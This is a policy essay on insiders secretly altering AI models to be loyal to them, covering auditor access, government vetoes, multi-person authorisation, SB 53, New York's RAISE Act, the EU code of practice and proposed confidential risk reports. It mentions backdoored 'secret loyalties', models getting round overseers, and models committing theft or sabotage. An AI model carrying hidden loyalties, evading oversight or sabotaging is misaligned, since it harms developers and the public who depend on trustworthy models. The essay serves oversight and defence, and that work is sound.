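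Outside auditors don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, although the company can still end their contract. Forethought thinks that to find a secret loyalty, they need access to a model's internal activity and its training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. If a company refuses to give outsiders this access, Forethought's second choice is an internal team with full access working alongside outsiders who see less. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI increase the number of people who could notice a secret loyalty, but they would raise the minimum number who must be involved only if a release needed their agreement.

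Governments have more power over a company than any auditor. AI Futures Project argues that a suitably concerned government should be able to prevent insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It recommends early transparency and, later, tamper-proof oversight of every employee. Forethought sees promise in contracts between governments and AI companies that could let each side veto particularly dangerous projects. But it also lists heads of state among the people most likely to misuse AI in this way. Giving one official a veto could just shift the problem to that official, so Forethought wants legislators from all major parties and independent experts to have the information as well.

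A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards before acting. Forethought concedes this, but replies that other powerful people would often resist, and that many leaders may be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. The second claim is a guess about character, though a sensible one. If it is right, raising the minimum number of people from one to two could prevent more attempts than such a small increase would seem to, because the leader would have to tell someone else the plan.

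### Laws and reporting duties on insiders who alter models

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) examines separate provisions in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which it describes as substantially identical in wording. These provisions require developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The only example in the provisions is a model that gets round its overseers, and they don't mention the separate danger of an employee altering a model.

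Both laws require companies to follow the plan they publish, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could comply while letting an engineer working alone change the final training data, if it hadn't promised otherwise. It is also unclear whether a change counts as "unauthorised" when the person who orders it is the one who grants authority.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses insiders more directly. As Delaney and colleagues report, its signatories commit to protect against insider threats, expressly including theft or sabotage by models themselves. They must also describe to the European AI Office all their security measures and how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The disclosure about model use could matter a great deal if agents replace the engineer. The code binds only its signatories, but other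 developers must still show that they comply with the AI Act. It is less clear how far the Act covers purely internal use.

Delaney and colleagues propose a common report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. It treats malicious modification by employees or contractors as a threat in its own right, including interference with the training of later models. The main things it would require a company to report about insiders' opportunities are:

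- roughly how many people can use a model, fine-tune it or reach its weights, counted separately
- how many can use versions with reduced safety filters
- which sensitive operations need several people's authorisation
- how the company logs and monitors access
- how its defences performed in tests that simulated an insider with outside help, for example from a foreign intelligence service

These details would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a published account of the defences could help an insider defeat them. That precaution is sensible, but customers and the public would have to trust the regulator to read and understand the annex. Delaney and colleagues warn that the reports' usefulness is limited by regulators' ability to assess them.

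The headcounts would be new and valuable, but they measure how many people could act, not the minimum number who would have to agree. If fifty people can fine-tune a model, that minimum might be one or three. The entry on authorisation comes closer to showing it, if the company also says who can waive the requirement and what the second person examines. A regulator could ask for the minimum directly by having each developer state the smallest number of employees who could put an altered model into use and describe how they would do it.

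Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope and says that defending against them needs more investment than the company has made.

Prosecution might deter some insiders, but the law is unsettled. Banerjee and Aarne say the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that act covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them.
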